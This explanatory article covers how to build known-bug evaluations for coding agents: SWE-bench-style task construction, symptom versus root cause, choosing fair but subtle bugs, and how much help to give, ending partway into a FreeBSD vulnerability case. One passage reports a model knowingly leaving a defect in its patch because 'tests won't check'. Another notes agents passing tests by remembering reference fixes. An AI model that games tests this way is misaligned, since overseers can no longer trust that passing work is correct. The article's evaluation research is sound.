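# Testing Coding Agents on a Known Software Bug

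## What a known-bug evaluation tests

A known-bug evaluation tests whether a coding agent can find the cause of a real bug that has already been fixed. A coding agent is a language model that uses software tools to read, run and edit code, working in a loop until it signals that the task is finished. The evaluator gives the agent the code from before the fix, usually with a report of what users saw go wrong, but withholds the known cause. Because the task stays the same, evaluators can use one bug to compare several models or successive versions of one model.

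Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, ran a small evaluation of this kind in April 2026. Its coding product, Claude Code, keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation so that the reasons for its previous edits remain available at each turn. In March the company shipped a change meant to make stale sessions cheaper to resume by clearing the old reasoning once when a user returned after more than an hour away. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the software instead kept clearing it at every turn for the rest of the session. Users complained that Claude had become forgetful, repeated itself and made odd tool choices. Anthropic believes the same fault caused separate complaints about usage limits running out too soon. The change had passed human and automated code review, unit tests and end-to-end tests, and engineers needed more than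 a week to find and confirm the cause.

As part of the investigation, Anthropic ran its automated review tool, Code Review, on the pull requests that had introduced the bug. (A pull request is a set of proposed code changes that colleagues review before it joins the main code.) Anthropic ran the tool with Opus 4.7, its newest model at the time, and with the previous model, Opus 4.6. Opus 4.7 found the bug when it had access to all the relevant repositories, but Opus 4.6 did not find it.

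The result suggests that the choice of model mattered, since the model is the obvious difference between the two attempts and the bug was hard enough that reviewers had missed it. Context seems to have mattered too, because Anthropic responded by letting its review tool read additional repositories. But Anthropic doesn't report how many times it ran each model, and an agent's answer can change from one run to the next. In *DISTDEBUG-BENCH*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave agents three attempts at each of 120 bugs in large distributed systems, and even a leading agent's diagnoses varied markedly between attempts on 19% of them. If both models had an even chance of spotting the bug on any given run, a single run of each would produce this outcome one time in four.

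### Symptom, cause and fix

The forgetfulness in the Anthropic case was a symptom, the wrong behaviour that a user reports or that appears in a log. The root cause was the fault in the code that produced it. The root cause can be hard to guess from the symptom. For example, a user whose usage limit ran out early had no reason to suspect the code that handled old reasoning.

A smaller example makes the distinction easier to work with. The idle-session bug is a constructed one, with Anthropic's bug as its model, and it fits in a few lines of Python:

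```python
IDLE_LIMIT = 3600  # seconds

def next_turn(session, message, now):
    session.history.append(message)
    if now - session.last_active > IDLE_LIMIT:
        session.trim = True
    if session.trim:
        session.history = session.history[-1:]  # keep only the latest message
    session.last_active = now
    reply = ask_model(session.history)
    session.history.append(reply)
    return reply
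```

Suppose a user chats until 9:00 and comes back at 10:30. The gap is 5,400 seconds, so the code sets the flag `trim` and cuts the history down to the new message, as intended. At 10:31 the user writes again. The gap is now only a minute, but nothing has reset the flag, so the code cuts the history to one message again and does so at every turn until the session ends. Users report that the assistant forgets what they have just told it and repeats itself.

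The correct fix is to add one line, `session.trim = False`, right after the trimming. Raising `IDLE_LIMIT` to 24 hours would be a surface fix, a change that removes the reported symptom but leaves the root cause in place. The user who took the 90-minute break would no longer see the problem, but anyone who came back after a weekend still would.

To turn the bug into a task, an evaluator needs a snapshot of the repository exactly as it stood before the fix, a reference fix, and a grader. The reference fix is the change human developers made to repair the bug, and benchmark papers often call it the gold patch. The grader turns the agent's output into a score, and for code it usually consists of tests. A fail-to-pass test fails on the snapshot and passes once the bug is fixed. For the idle-session bug, such a test could leave a session idle for two hours, send two messages a minute apart, and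 check that the model receives both on the second turn. A pass-to-pass test passes before and after the fix and checks behaviour that the fix should not change, such as a session without long pauses keeping its whole history.

### The SWE-bench recipe

Collections of real bugs, each with a faulty and a repaired version, existed before coding agents. *Defects4J* (Just, Jalali and Ernst, 2014) gathered 357 bugs from five Java programs, when researchers commonly studied testing methods on faults they had planted by hand. *BugsInPy* (Widyasari, Sim and colleagues, 2020) collected 493 bugs from 17 Python projects, which took an estimated 831 hours. It included a bug only if the bug was in the source code, a test from the repaired version failed on the faulty one, and the fix contained no unrelated changes. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) automated most of the selection and used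 the resulting tasks to test language models. OpenAI then had 93 software developers screen 1,699 of the tasks and kept 500, as described in *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024). This set became a standard measure until OpenAI abandoned it in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

Most later benchmarks of this type follow the procedure of Jimenez and colleagues, or a variant of it:

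1. They collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects on GitHub, a site where programmers store and discuss code.
2. They kept the pull requests that the project had accepted, that resolved an issue (a user's bug report or feature request), and that changed the project's test files. A change to the tests suggests that the developer wrote a check for the problem.
3. For each candidate they added only the new tests to the old code and ran them, then added the rest of the pull request and ran them again. They dropped every candidate without at least one fail-to-pass test, and any that would not install or run. This left 2,294 tasks, roughly one pull request in forty.
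4. The model receives the text of the issue and the snapshot. It has to return a patch, a file that lists which lines to change and how. It does not see the tests.
5. The evaluator applies the patch and runs the tests. If the patch applies and every test passes, the task counts as resolved, and a model's score is the percentage of tasks it resolves.

The task is hard mostly because the codebase is so large. The average issue is 195 words long and the average codebase has 438,000 lines, while the reference fix adds or removes about 33 lines. In 2023 the best model, Claude 2, resolved 1.96% of the tasks. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* puts the leading models above 80% on SWE-bench Verified by the start of 2026.

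Part of that rise came from improvements to the harness, the software that supplies a model's prompt, tools and limits and carries out its commands. An agent is a model and its harness together. OpenAI noted that GPT-4 resolved 2.7% of a smaller SWE-bench set in an early harness and 28.3% of the same set in a better one. A known-bug score therefore measures the model and harness together, and attributing a difference in scores to the model alone requires holding the harness fixed.

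A team can apply the same method to a single bug of its own. It can also check by hand much of what Jimenez and colleagues had to leave to filters, such as whether the issue describes a bug at all. Their dataset includes feature requests, which have no root cause to find.

### Two meanings of "regression"

In ordinary software engineering, developers who have fixed the idle-session bug add the fail-to-pass test to the project as a regression test and run it on every later version of the program, so they notice if the bug returns. A regression-style evaluation of models instead reuses the same buggy program each time the model or its harness changes. A failure then means that the new agent did not fix a bug that an earlier one could.

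A reliable software test gives the same result on the same code every time, so one failure is enough to stop a release. But an agent may solve a task on one run and fail it on the next, so the evaluator has to look at how often it succeeds over several runs.

Anthropic separates regression evaluations, which an agent should pass nearly every time, from capability evaluations, which should start with a low pass rate and leave room to improve. A bug that only the newest model finds belongs in a capability evaluation, and it can move to a regression evaluation once every new model finds it reliably. Anthropic's training material recommends that the team responsible for each production incident write an evaluation for it and keep that evaluation in the suite.

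### Finding, diagnosing and repairing

An agent may find a bug that nobody has pointed out, diagnose one that a user has reported, or repair one. These are separate abilities, and the evaluator has to decide which a task measures.

Code Review looks for bugs in new pull requests. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* describes several agents that search each pull request in parallel, check suspected bugs to weed out false positives, and rank the rest by severity. They work from the code change, before any user has reported a problem. The comparison of Opus 4.7 with Opus 4.6 therefore tested the ability to find a bug, though the test was fairly easy because Anthropic had already narrowed the search to the pull requests that contained it.

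*Active-SWE* (Li, Deng and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a bug report helps by running the same models with and without the report on a subset of its tasks. Claude Opus 4.8 resolved 59% of the tasks with a report and 26% without. GLM-5.2, an open model, resolved 58% with a report and 17% without. Two models that perform about equally on reported bugs can apparently differ a good deal when they have to find the bug themselves.

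Even the agents without a report had some help, because Li and colleagues gave them a list of files to inspect, taken from the reference fix. In a small side experiment, they asked GLM-5.2 to review two whole repositories, each with ten recorded bugs, in a single run, and it fixed none of the bugs. When it reviewed the same repositories a few files at a time, it fixed two bugs in one and one in the other. The models also struggled with "State & Lifecycle" bugs, the category where the idle-session bug would fall. In that bug, each line looks reasonable, and the fault is a flag that persists after it is no longer needed.

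In a diagnosis task, the agent starts from a symptom. For the idle-session bug, it would get the snapshot and the complaint about forgetting, and a good answer would name the flag that nothing resets. In the benchmark of Jiang and colleagues, the agent similarly receives an incident report, any accompanying logs or stack traces, and the snapshot, and must return the blocks of code that caused the failure. Human annotators marked the correct blocks in advance. In 68% of the reports, the text never names the faulty function. The best model tested, GPT-6 Astra, found 86% of the right files and 73% of the right blocks but only 58% of the right lines, so an agent that finds the right area of the code has not necessarily understood the bug.

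Repair also requires writing a change that removes the fault and breaks nothing else. Researchers can study this step separately by giving every repair agent the same diagnosis of a bug. *Improving Repair Agents with Cause-Chain Diagnoses* (2026) does this for 300 SWE-bench bugs, using a tool called FORECAST that derives each diagnosis by tracing failing and passing tests, without looking at the developers' fix. Diagnosis seems to influence repair. In a pilot on six bugs, Jiang and colleagues found that a repair agent edited the faulty block in 50% of attempts with a good diagnosis, 11% with no diagnosis, and 0% with a poor one. The sample is very small, but the result is in the expected direction.

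### Why a passing patch is indirect evidence

SWE-bench scores only the patch. Its tests check what the program does after the change, so a pass does not prove that the agent understood the bug. Agents that pass often do understand it, but an agent can also produce the required behaviour without finding the cause.

The surface fix for the idle-session bug is an example. The fail-to-pass test described above leaves a session idle for two hours. With the limit at 24 hours, that pause no longer sets the flag, so the model receives both messages and the test passes, even though the code still lacks the reset.

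Researchers in automated program repair call a patch plausible if it passes the available tests, whether or not it is correct. A correct patch must meet the requirement on every input the program is meant to handle, and a finite set of tests covers only some of those inputs. *Patch Correctness in Automated Program Repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) points out that a fail-to-pass test is only known to distinguish the faulty version from the reference version. It may cover a single example of the behaviour users want. In SWE-bench, 60% of the tasks have exactly one such test.

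A repair tool can produce a patch that passes the tests without diagnosing the bug. GenProg, an early example, used a program's tests to guide a search through variants of the program, which required no explanation of the bug. Wu and colleagues review an analysis of two later tools, SPR and Prophet, which found that plausible but wrong patches outnumbered correct ones by orders of magnitude. That ratio does not carry over to language models, which read the code and reason about it, but an agent built on one can still pass the tests without a diagnosis, for example by remembering the reference fix from its training data.

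*From Faulty Claims to Incorrect Patches* (2026) provides some direct evidence of what agents believe while they write passing patches. Wang, Huang and colleagues ran four open-weight models on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench, and recorded the models' written reasoning. A language model extracted each checkable claim about the task or the code, and an agent checked the claims against the original repository. Of the 212 runs that resolved their task, 205 contained at least one false claim.

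This is less serious than it sounds, because an average run contained 191 claims, and the agent often corrected a mistake later or wrote a patch that did not depend on it. The wrong patches that passed the tests are more revealing. In one, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash added a method to JavaScript arrays in a way that made the method itself show up in some loops over an array's contents. The model left the defect in place because, it reasoned, "tests won't check".

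A failed patch also doesn't prove that the agent misunderstood the bug. Wang and colleagues examined 188 failed patches and traced 127 of them to a false claim in the agent's reasoning. They found no such claim for the other 61. Some of those agents may have understood the bug well enough but made a coding mistake, which patch-based scoring would count the same as a wrong diagnosis.

An evaluator can ask the agent for a diagnosis and score it alongside the patch or instead of it. This takes human labour. Jiang and colleagues had three people independently mark the faulty code for each bug and then reconcile their labels. With these labels, they could include bugs that no existing test exercises. In distributed systems, engineers usually have no such test when they begin to look for the cause.

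## Choosing a bug that is subtle but fair

A bug that every model finds, or that no model could find, is useless for comparing models. The choice of bug also matters a great deal between these extremes. *DDBench* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave ten models 31 hard bugs from distributed systems, which are programs that run on several machines and coordinate over a network. In its statistical analysis, the variation between bugs was about five times the variation between models. The hard bugs also separated models that had looked alike. Six of the ten have published scores on SWE-bench Verified within 7 percentage points of each other, but their pass rates on the hard bugs ranged from 10% to 52%. The difference in spread is large, though the comparison is rough because most of the published scores are the developers' own.

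### What makes a bug subtle

Engineers tend to call a bug subtle when it took them a long time to find, which depends partly on who was looking. Four properties are easier to measure: the distance between the failure and its cause, whether the bug report names the faulty code, how many places in the code contribute to the bug, and how reliably the failure reproduces.

Jiang and colleagues drew the 120 bugs in DistDebug-Bench from 11 distributed systems. To measure how far each failure was from its fault, they used the stack trace, a list of the function calls in progress when a program fails, and compared its first entry from the project's own code with the location of the fault. The two were in the same file in 13 bugs and close by in 6. In 26, the program failed in a different component from the one at fault, and the other 75 reports had no usable stack trace. Of the reports that name no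 faulty function, 32 name a faulty file or class, and 50 name no relevant code. In 55 bugs, more than one block of code is at fault. The median block is four lines long, so a small fault can still be hard to find.

One of the bugs comes from ZooKeeper, a service that other distributed programs use to keep shared data consistent. A server recorded a change in its log, but the other two servers restarted before they received it and formed a new majority without it. When the first server restarted, it replayed the change from its log and ended up with data the others lacked. The bug report focuses on how the servers elect a leader, and agents often searched only the folder with the election code. But the main fault was one folder up, in a shutdown function that kept an old copy of the database in memory across a restart.

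The evidence in a bug report has a large effect on how hard the bug is to diagnose. Jiang and colleagues scored each diagnosis by the share of the faulty blocks it reached. Among bugs without a stack trace, GPT-6 Astra averaged 94.8% when the report named a faulty function (16 bugs) and 65.6% when it named no relevant code (42 bugs). The older GPT-5.2-Codex averaged 82.8% and 44.9% on the same two groups. It did worst, at 14.3%, on seven bugs where the report named no relevant code and the stack trace led to the wrong component. A misleading trace may be worse than none, although seven bugs are too few to be sure.

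Agents seem to depend on these clues because they rarely recover from a bad start. Only 9 of 80 sampled successful runs ended with a diagnosis outside the first two source files the agent opened.

Bugs with informative reports could also be easier in other ways. Yan and colleagues avoided this problem by testing each bug twice, once with only a description of the symptom and once with added logs, traces or notes on suspicious code that did not name the fault. On the 31 hard bugs, the extra material raised the average pass rate from 31% to 50%, but it did not always help. In one case, a test had failed because disk use grew past 512 MB. The cause was a blocked network thread, but Claude Opus 4.6 noticed that the storage engine had a default limit of the same size and spent 45 of its 205 steps reading the storage code.

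### How few bugs qualify

Jiang and colleagues considered only closed issues with a linked fix and a description of a concrete failure. They prioritised serious failures that users had encountered in stable releases. Each issue had to contain enough evidence to diagnose the bug without revealing its cause, so they removed later comments that gave the cause away. They also rejected fixes that consisted mainly of refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does), unrelated cleanup or changes to tests, because annotators need to see which lines were at fault. For the same reason, they dropped fixes that changed more than 100 lines of source code unless the faulty lines still stood out.

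For ZooKeeper, the search started with 4,789 public issues, and automatic filters left 99. Manual inspection of a sample of 50 left 18. If the other 49 were similar, about 36 of the original issues would qualify, or fewer than one in a hundred. The manual work is more manageable than that figure suggests, since about one in three of the candidates inspected by hand qualified.

Yan and colleagues select more directly for subtlety. They reject a bug if an agent could diagnose it from the stack trace or error log alone, or from the code alone, so the agent has to combine the two. They reject issues whose text already names the faulty function or describes the repair. They also reject fixes scattered over many unrelated modules, because such bugs test how much code an agent can change more than how well it can diagnose. An AI agent applied these rules first, and five researchers then reviewed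 every bug that passed.

### Hard for the right reasons

A task can also be hard because the evaluator left out something essential. In *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues (2026) told the engineers who wrote their 100 coding tasks that difficulty "must come from reasoning, never from withheld information". They accept four sources of difficulty: combining knowledge of several modules, weighing a real trade-off, following an unwritten convention that is visible in the code, and making an early decision that shapes later steps.

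They forbid tasks that depend on a fact found nowhere in the repository, and tasks that accept only one implementation when the instructions don't hint at it. To keep tasks from being too easy, they also forbid those where a single file gives away the whole answer or where the agent can read the grader or the reference solution.

These rules cover coding tasks in general, but for a known bug they suggest checking whether a competent engineer who doesn't know the cause could find it from what the agent receives. The evaluator can write down each step from the symptom to the cause and note where the agent would find the fact needed for that step. Yan and colleagues keep a document like this for every bug, marking which steps rely on runtime evidence and which on reading the code. If a step depends on a colleague's memory or on a log that the agent can't see, the evaluator should supply the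 missing fact or pick another bug. It also helps to have an engineer try the task without having seen the fix.

Real incidents can easily fail this test. In *Where LLM Agents Get Stuck Debugging Databases*, Pinto (2026) followed Claude Code through eight database incidents in a company's messaging system. Five depended on how simultaneous operations interacted. In all five, the agent started with a wrong explanation and lacked some evidence from the live system, and in four it also made a reasoning error.

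One of the five involved a deadlock, in which two database operations each wait for a lock that the other holds. The database server's log contained the full report of which operation was waiting for which, but the agent could read only the application's log, which cut the message off partway. A task built from this incident would be fair only if the agent could read the full report.

Another incident comes closer to a fair test. The agent proposed six wrong causes for a slowdown before it checked a limit in a configuration file. It could have read that file from the start, although live measurements would have led it to the limit sooner. Pinto took part in the work and classified the incidents alone, so the study is better evidence of how a task can be unfair than of how often tasks are unfair.

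A bug can also be unfair to model A if an evaluator picks it because A missed it, and then uses it to compare A with model B. A's miss may have been bad luck, but the comparison is biased against A because the bug was chosen for that miss. *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) tested 12 models as reviewers of hardware designs and picked out the 22 designs that at least half of the models got wrong. Mahmud recommends these designs as a target for future models, not as an unbiased test of the original 12.

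### Public, private and injected bugs

Public issue trackers are the easiest place to find bugs. They often hold the report, the old code and the fix together, and anyone can rerun the resulting task. The main drawback is that models may have seen the fix in training. Vrdoljak and colleagues therefore forbid tasks based on publicly fixed bugs but allow tasks based on open issues, for which the task's author writes a fix and keeps it unpublished. These are still real problems, but the author has to identify the cause correctly without confirmation from the project's maintainers.

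A private incident also avoids public exposure, and it comes from the kind of code that a company's agents will work on. The engineers who solved it can also say what evidence they needed. Anthropic's bug with the cleared reasoning was such an incident. But outsiders usually can't check the results, and evidence can disappear quickly. In the incidents that Pinto studied, database locks were often gone by the time the agent looked for them. A team that wants to reuse its incidents should save the logs and the exact version of the code while the incident is still open.

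An evaluator can also insert a new bug into a real project. Qi, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *WITNESSGYM*, produced 1,300 faulty versions of six Java projects in this way for about $16,500, or $13 each. Their method has four steps:

1. They record which functions each of the project's existing tests runs.
2. A coding agent inserts one of ten types of bug into those functions.
3. They rebuild the project and rerun the test. If the test does not expose the bug, the agent tries again, up to a limit.
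4. They rewrite the surrounding code so that the bug looks less like a textbook example, and check that the test still exposes it.

The agents under evaluation were then told the type and location of each bug and had to write a test that triggered it. This task differs from diagnosis, but the results show that injection lets an evaluator adjust the difficulty. On one type of bug, GPT-5.4 succeeded 80% of the time when the original test had run through at most 40 functions, and 52% when it had run through more than 120.

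Qi and colleagues tested whether the injected bugs looked realistic. They paired 700 of them with 700 historical bugs, matched by project and size of edit, and asked two language models to pick the more realistic bug in each pair from the code changes alone. The models picked the historical bug 51.6% and 52.1% of the time, barely better than chance. When the researchers added conspicuous oddities to some of the injected code, the same models picked correctly 92% and 84.5% of the time, which shows that they could detect obvious fakes.

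An injected bug may be easier to find than a real one, even if it looks real. Mahmud compared real and injected bugs in the same 42 hardware designs, and the 12 models together missed 28 of 504 real bugs but only 9 of 504 injected ones. The injected bugs were simple changes to a single operator, and most of the real ones were mistakes by AI code generators, so the gap may differ for more elaborate injections. According to *SWE-Hub* (2026), a likely reason for such gaps is that a small local change tends to cause a failure close to the change.

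How an injected bug is created also matters. In *BugPilot* (2025), agents told to insert bugs produced ones that were far simpler than real bugs and too much alike. The researchers also had agents add new features and kept the cases where the agent accidentally broke an existing test. These accidental bugs were the hardest of the synthetic bugs the paper compared. They also resemble Anthropic's bug, which was an accidental side effect of an intended improvement.

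However, *BugPilot* and Qi and colleagues keep only bugs that an existing test catches. Neither method would have kept Anthropic's bug, which had passed the company's tests. For a team that needs only one bug, a well-documented private incident is probably the best choice. Injection is more useful when the team needs many bugs or has to keep replacing them.

### Bugs that need a running program

Concurrency bugs can be hard to diagnose from the code alone because they depend on the order in which simultaneous operations happen. In one incident that Pinto describes, a process read a batch of database rows, a second process deleted some of them, and the first then failed when it tried to update the deleted rows. The code shows that this order of events is possible, but only evidence from the running system can show that it happened.

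Agents working on their own seem to find few bugs of this kind. *PROBE* (2026) compares bugs that coding agents found with bugs that people had fixed. A particular input was enough to trigger 84% of the agent-found bugs, compared with 74% of the human-fixed ones. Only 5% of the agent-found bugs needed a particular environment, such as a certain platform or software version, compared with 11% of the human-fixed ones. Under 1% needed a person to look at the output or use the interface, compared with 4%. Bugs that depend on timing, concurrency or load were also rarer among the agents' findings.

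Several benchmarks now include such bugs. Concurrency is the root cause of 28 of the 120 bugs in DistDebug-Bench. Snorkel AI's *Senior SWE-Bench* takes its bug tasks from pull requests whose authors needed logs, profiling data (measurements of where a program spends its time) or reproduction steps. It presents each task as a user's description of the behaviour. DAPLab's *ConcurBugBench*, which was still in development in July 2026, contains nearly 200 real concurrency bugs from Go, Rust, C and C++ programs. It gives separate scores for finding, reproducing and repairing a bug. Concurrency bugs share no single sign, such as a crash, so each one needs its own check for whether the faulty behaviour occurred.

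A test for a bug is only useful if the failure appears reliably. If a bug shows up in one run out of ten, a patch that does nothing will pass a single test nine times out of ten. Yan and colleagues made the failures more reliable by fixing random seeds, replacing timed pauses with waits for a specific condition, and repeating the triggering step. They dropped any bug that was still unstable after five rounds of this work.

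The evaluator also has to decide whether the agent will get its runtime evidence from recorded logs and traces or from an environment where it can trigger the failure itself. On the four concurrency bugs in the hard set of Yan and colleagues, recorded evidence raised the average pass rate from 30% to 75%, though four bugs are a small sample.

### What clean fixes leave out

Most of these selection rules favour bugs with small, clean fixes because those are the easiest to label and grade. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmark excludes failures fixed mainly by broad refactoring or configuration changes, and does not represent incident response as a whole. Such rules would exclude two incidents in Pinto's study. In one, the team fixed a slowdown by raising a limit in the configuration file, which left no repaired code to label. In the other, the system kept running out of memory,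 and the team added more and postponed the real repair, so there was no reference fix.

This kind of selection could make scores too high or too low. Leaving out bugs with sprawling fixes or unreliable failures probably removes many hard ones, while leaving out issues that name the faulty function removes easy ones. Epoch AI, a research organisation, described SWE-bench Verified as a somewhat biased subset of real coding work, with clearly written issues and unambiguous solutions, and noted that most of its tasks were simple bug fixes. A pass rate on selected bugs is therefore a poor estimate of the share of a team's bugs that an agent could diagnose. This matters less when comparing two models on the same bug, although the model that does better on tidy bugs may not do better on messy ones.

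The idle-session bug is fair but not very subtle. It is harder to find because the complaint about forgetting doesn't mention any code or include a stack trace. A test can reproduce the failure every time without waiting, because the function receives the current time as an argument. But the whole fault is in one short function, where an engineer could spot the missing reset just by reading the code, so the bug would fail Yan and colleagues' admission rules. The bug would be harder to find, and still fair, if one module set the flag and another trimmed the history, and if the codebase were large but the agent could read all of it.

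## Preparing the code and deciding what to tell the model

After choosing a bug, the evaluator has to rebuild the software as it was before the fix and decide what to tell the agent about the problem. This information can affect the score more than the choice of model does. *SWE-sweep* (Lieret, Ma and colleagues, 2026) gave two OpenAI models the same 684 bugs with varying amounts of help. The stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, fixed 4.8% of them when it had only the code, while the weaker one, GPT-5.6 Luna, fixed 36.8% when it also had the text of the bug reports.

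### Rebuilding the faulty version

The preparation takes five steps:

1. Pin the commit. A commit is a saved version of the code with a permanent identifier. The evaluator records the identifier of the last commit before the fix, because a branch name such as "main" points to newer code as the project moves on. For *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, engineers wrote each task against a pinned commit. The agent's copy must not contain later commits, since one of them is the fix.
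2. Build a container, a packaged environment that holds the program and everything it needs to run. Every library needs an exact version, or a later update could hide the bug or stop the program from building. For Active-SWE, Li and colleagues had an AI agent do this work. It looked for the project's build and test commands, wrote the set-up files, ran them, and corrected them until they worked or it ran out of turns.
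3. Confirm that the failure reproduces. The fail-to-pass test should fail in the container, and then pass once the evaluator applies the reference fix.
4. Decide which tools the agent has, and how long it may use them.
5. Write the bug report from what people knew before the fix.

The third step eliminates many bugs. Lieret and colleagues applied the fixes for 19,470 candidate bugs to the commits they had picked, but could then reproduce only 9,057 of the bugs. A team with a single bug should do better, because SWE-sweep puts many bugs from each project into one shared commit, often months older than the fixes.

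For the fourth step, Lieret and colleagues gave each agent a terminal in a container with 16 virtual processors, 64 GB of memory and no internet access. They stopped each run after 1,000 steps or 12 hours. They used mini-SWE-agent, a simple harness in which the model can only run terminal commands.

Changing the set of tools can change which model looks better. On a subset of Active-SWE, Claude Opus 4.8 resolved 21% of the tasks in Claude Code and GPT-5.5 resolved 19%. In mini-SWE-agent, Opus resolved 12% and GPT-5.5 resolved 18%.

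### Writing the report

The person who writes the bug report usually knows the cause and can easily give too much away. The safest method is to copy the original complaint as it was before anyone diagnosed the bug. If the evaluator has to write a new report, it should contain only what a user or an operator could have observed. The AI-written bug reports in *SWE-Hub* likewise describe symptoms, not root causes. Names from the code are a common giveaway. As an example of an over-specified task, Snorkel AI shows a SWE-bench Pro instruction with 6,008 characters and about 39 such names.

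A fair report of the idle-session bug might read:

> I left a chat open over lunch, and the assistant has kept forgetting things since I came back. I told it the name of my project, and one message later it asked me for the name. Starting a new chat helps. The assistant should remember what I said a minute ago.

This one gives the cause away:

> After a session has been idle for more than an hour, the history is trimmed on every turn instead of only once. It looks as if the flag is never cleared.

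The second report would still be unfair without its last sentence, because it mentions that the program trims a history. No user can see that, and an agent that reads the word "trimmed" only has to search the code for it. The lunch break in the first report is also a strong clue. An evaluator who knows the cause will be tempted to add this detail, but it belongs in the report only if somebody mentioned it before the diagnosis.

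Real requests are usually much shorter than the reports in benchmarks. *RealSWE* (Kim, Gwon and colleagues, 2026) examined 718 opening requests from developers' sessions with coding agents. In 88% of them, the developer stated only the problem, sometimes with an incidental detail such as a link or a date. Only 7% of the task descriptions in SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro were that sparse.

To find out how much this matters, Kim and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to split the benchmark descriptions into types of information, such as the observed failure, the desired behaviour and the steps to reproduce the problem. They then had it reword the text in the casual style of real requests. This produced 381 families of tasks. The tasks in each family share the same code and reference fix, and differ only in the information and wording of the request.

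They ran seven models three times each. With realistic requests, the share of tasks resolved fell by 6.4 percentage points on average, and by 9.1 points for bug fixes alone. MiMo V2.5 Pro rose from fourth place to second, passing Qwen3.7 Plus and DeepSeek V4 Flash, but those three models were within 2.5 points of one another under both conditions, so the new order could easily be noise.

Kim and colleagues tested four of the models on bug reports with one type of information removed at a time. Removing the description of the desired behaviour lowered scores by 8 points on average, with a similar drop for each model. Removing the reproduction steps or the details of the user's environment made no measurable difference, and neither did the casual wording.

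Stating the desired behaviour may help partly because it reveals what the hidden tests will check. That is still a good reason to include it, since an agent that has found the cause shouldn't fail because it guessed wrong about what users wanted. The last sentence of the fair report above states the desired behaviour without pointing to any code.

The result on reproduction steps may not hold for subtle bugs. Yan and colleagues found that logs and traces helped considerably on hard bugs in distributed systems. A bug that appears only after a long pause is also hard to diagnose if nobody mentions the pause. Kim and colleagues didn't test the strongest models of the time, which might be better at filling in missing information.

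### A ladder of help

A report is only one form of help. The evaluator can offer less, by giving the agent no report at all, or more, by pointing to the faulty code. Each addition takes over part of the agent's work, so the task measures something narrower:

| The agent receives | The task measures whether it can |
|---|---|
| The whole repository, with no report | notice a bug that nobody has pointed out |
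| A report of the symptom as well | trace known wrong behaviour back to its cause |
| The name of the faulty file as well | find the cause when the search covers one file |
| The name of the faulty function as well | see what is wrong with a short piece of code |
| A description of the mechanism as well | confirm an explanation and write the fix |

The symptom report is usually the best choice for comparing how well models diagnose bugs, because an engineer on a real incident starts with the same information.

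The ladder combines information about what is going wrong with information about where to look. Lieret and colleagues tested these two kinds of help separately on their 684 bugs from 20 projects. In most conditions, the agent had to fix all of a project's bugs in a single run.

| Help given | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.8% | 2.0% |
| Names of the files that the fixes changed | 11.0% | 4.8% |
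| Line numbers that the fixes changed | 19.2% | 10.7% |
| Line numbers, one bug per run | 39.2% | 31.3% |
| Bug reports | 75.3% | 36.8% |
| Bug reports and line numbers | 78.1% | 43.8% |
| Bug reports and line numbers, one bug per run | 87.3% | 82.9% |

Telling the model what was wrong helped far more than telling it where to look. Without a bug report, Sol failed on most of the bugs, even when it was given the exact lines and had only one bug to fix at a time. However, the reports were ordinary GitHub issues, which sometimes name the faulty code or propose a fix. A report that described only symptoms would probably help less.

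The set-up can also hide a difference between models. With reports and line numbers, Sol led Luna by 34 points when each had to fix many bugs in one run, but by only 4 points when each run covered a single bug. Much of Sol's advantage apparently came from keeping track of a long list of problems, which a single-bug evaluation doesn't test. A team that wants to distinguish two strong models using one bug should therefore avoid telling them where the bug is.

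### Searching without a report

Without a bug report, the agent has to work out what the program is supposed to do before it can recognise a fault. Lieret and colleagues therefore kept a bug only if the repository showed the correct behaviour, for example in its documentation, types or existing tests. Three language models judged each candidate three times, and a single dissent was enough to reject it. This removed 40% of the candidates. The idle-session bug might be rejected too, because no comment in the code explains that the program should trim the history only once per pause.

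The full benchmark has 4,068 bugs in 100 projects. Sol fixed 4.7% of them, the most of any model in the paper. GPT-6 Astra, which the paper doesn't cover, scored 9.5% on the benchmark's first public leaderboard at less than half of Sol's cost per project, according to *全新代码智能体基准 SWE-sweep 发布* (杨, 2026).

If an agent breaks any existing test, none of its fixes in that project count. This rule can't account for most of the difference, because it also applied when Sol fixed three quarters of the bugs with reports. The size of the codebase seems to matter a lot. Sol fixed 13.4% of the bugs in projects with fewer than 100,000 lines of code and 1.2% in those with more than 500,000.

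Opus 4.8 had the best result on the 400 tasks of Active-SWE, but it resolved only 20% even with a list of files to review. Li and colleagues tested how the length of that list affects the result on a smaller set of tasks. GLM-5.2 resolved 15% with the original list and 15% when they added five files that the fix had not touched. It resolved 10% with 20 extra files and 2.5% with every source file in the repository. The scores are all multiples of 2.5%, so the set probably had 40 tasks, and the last score would then be a single success. The decline is steep enough to be believable even with so few tasks.

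Agents that score low on recorded bugs may still have found other real bugs. Li and colleagues also asked each agent to write tests that reproduced the bugs it believed it had fixed, and human experts compared the confirmed ones with the recorded bugs. 10% of GPT-5.5's confirmed bugs matched a recorded one, as did 48% of Opus 4.8's. The rest appear to have been real bugs that nobody had recorded.

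If an evaluation has only one known bug, an agent given a large repository and no bug report may fail only because it spent its time on other bugs. To test whether an agent can find bugs unaided, the evaluator needs either many recorded bugs or a much smaller area to search. Anthropic's test of its review tool limited the search to the pull requests that had introduced the bug.

### The same flaw with more and less help

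In April 2026, two security companies tested language models on the same known bug and published nearly opposite headlines. The bug, CVE-2026-4747, was in FreeBSD, an open-source operating system. *rpcsec_gss*, by the FreeBSD developer markj (2026), describes a function that copied an incoming network message into a fixed amount of memory without checking that the message would fit. An outsider could use the resulting overflow to run code on the machine. The fix added the missing check. Anthropic had said that Claude Mythos Preview, a model it released only to selected organisations, discovered the bug. Other companies wanted to know whether ordinary models could find it too.

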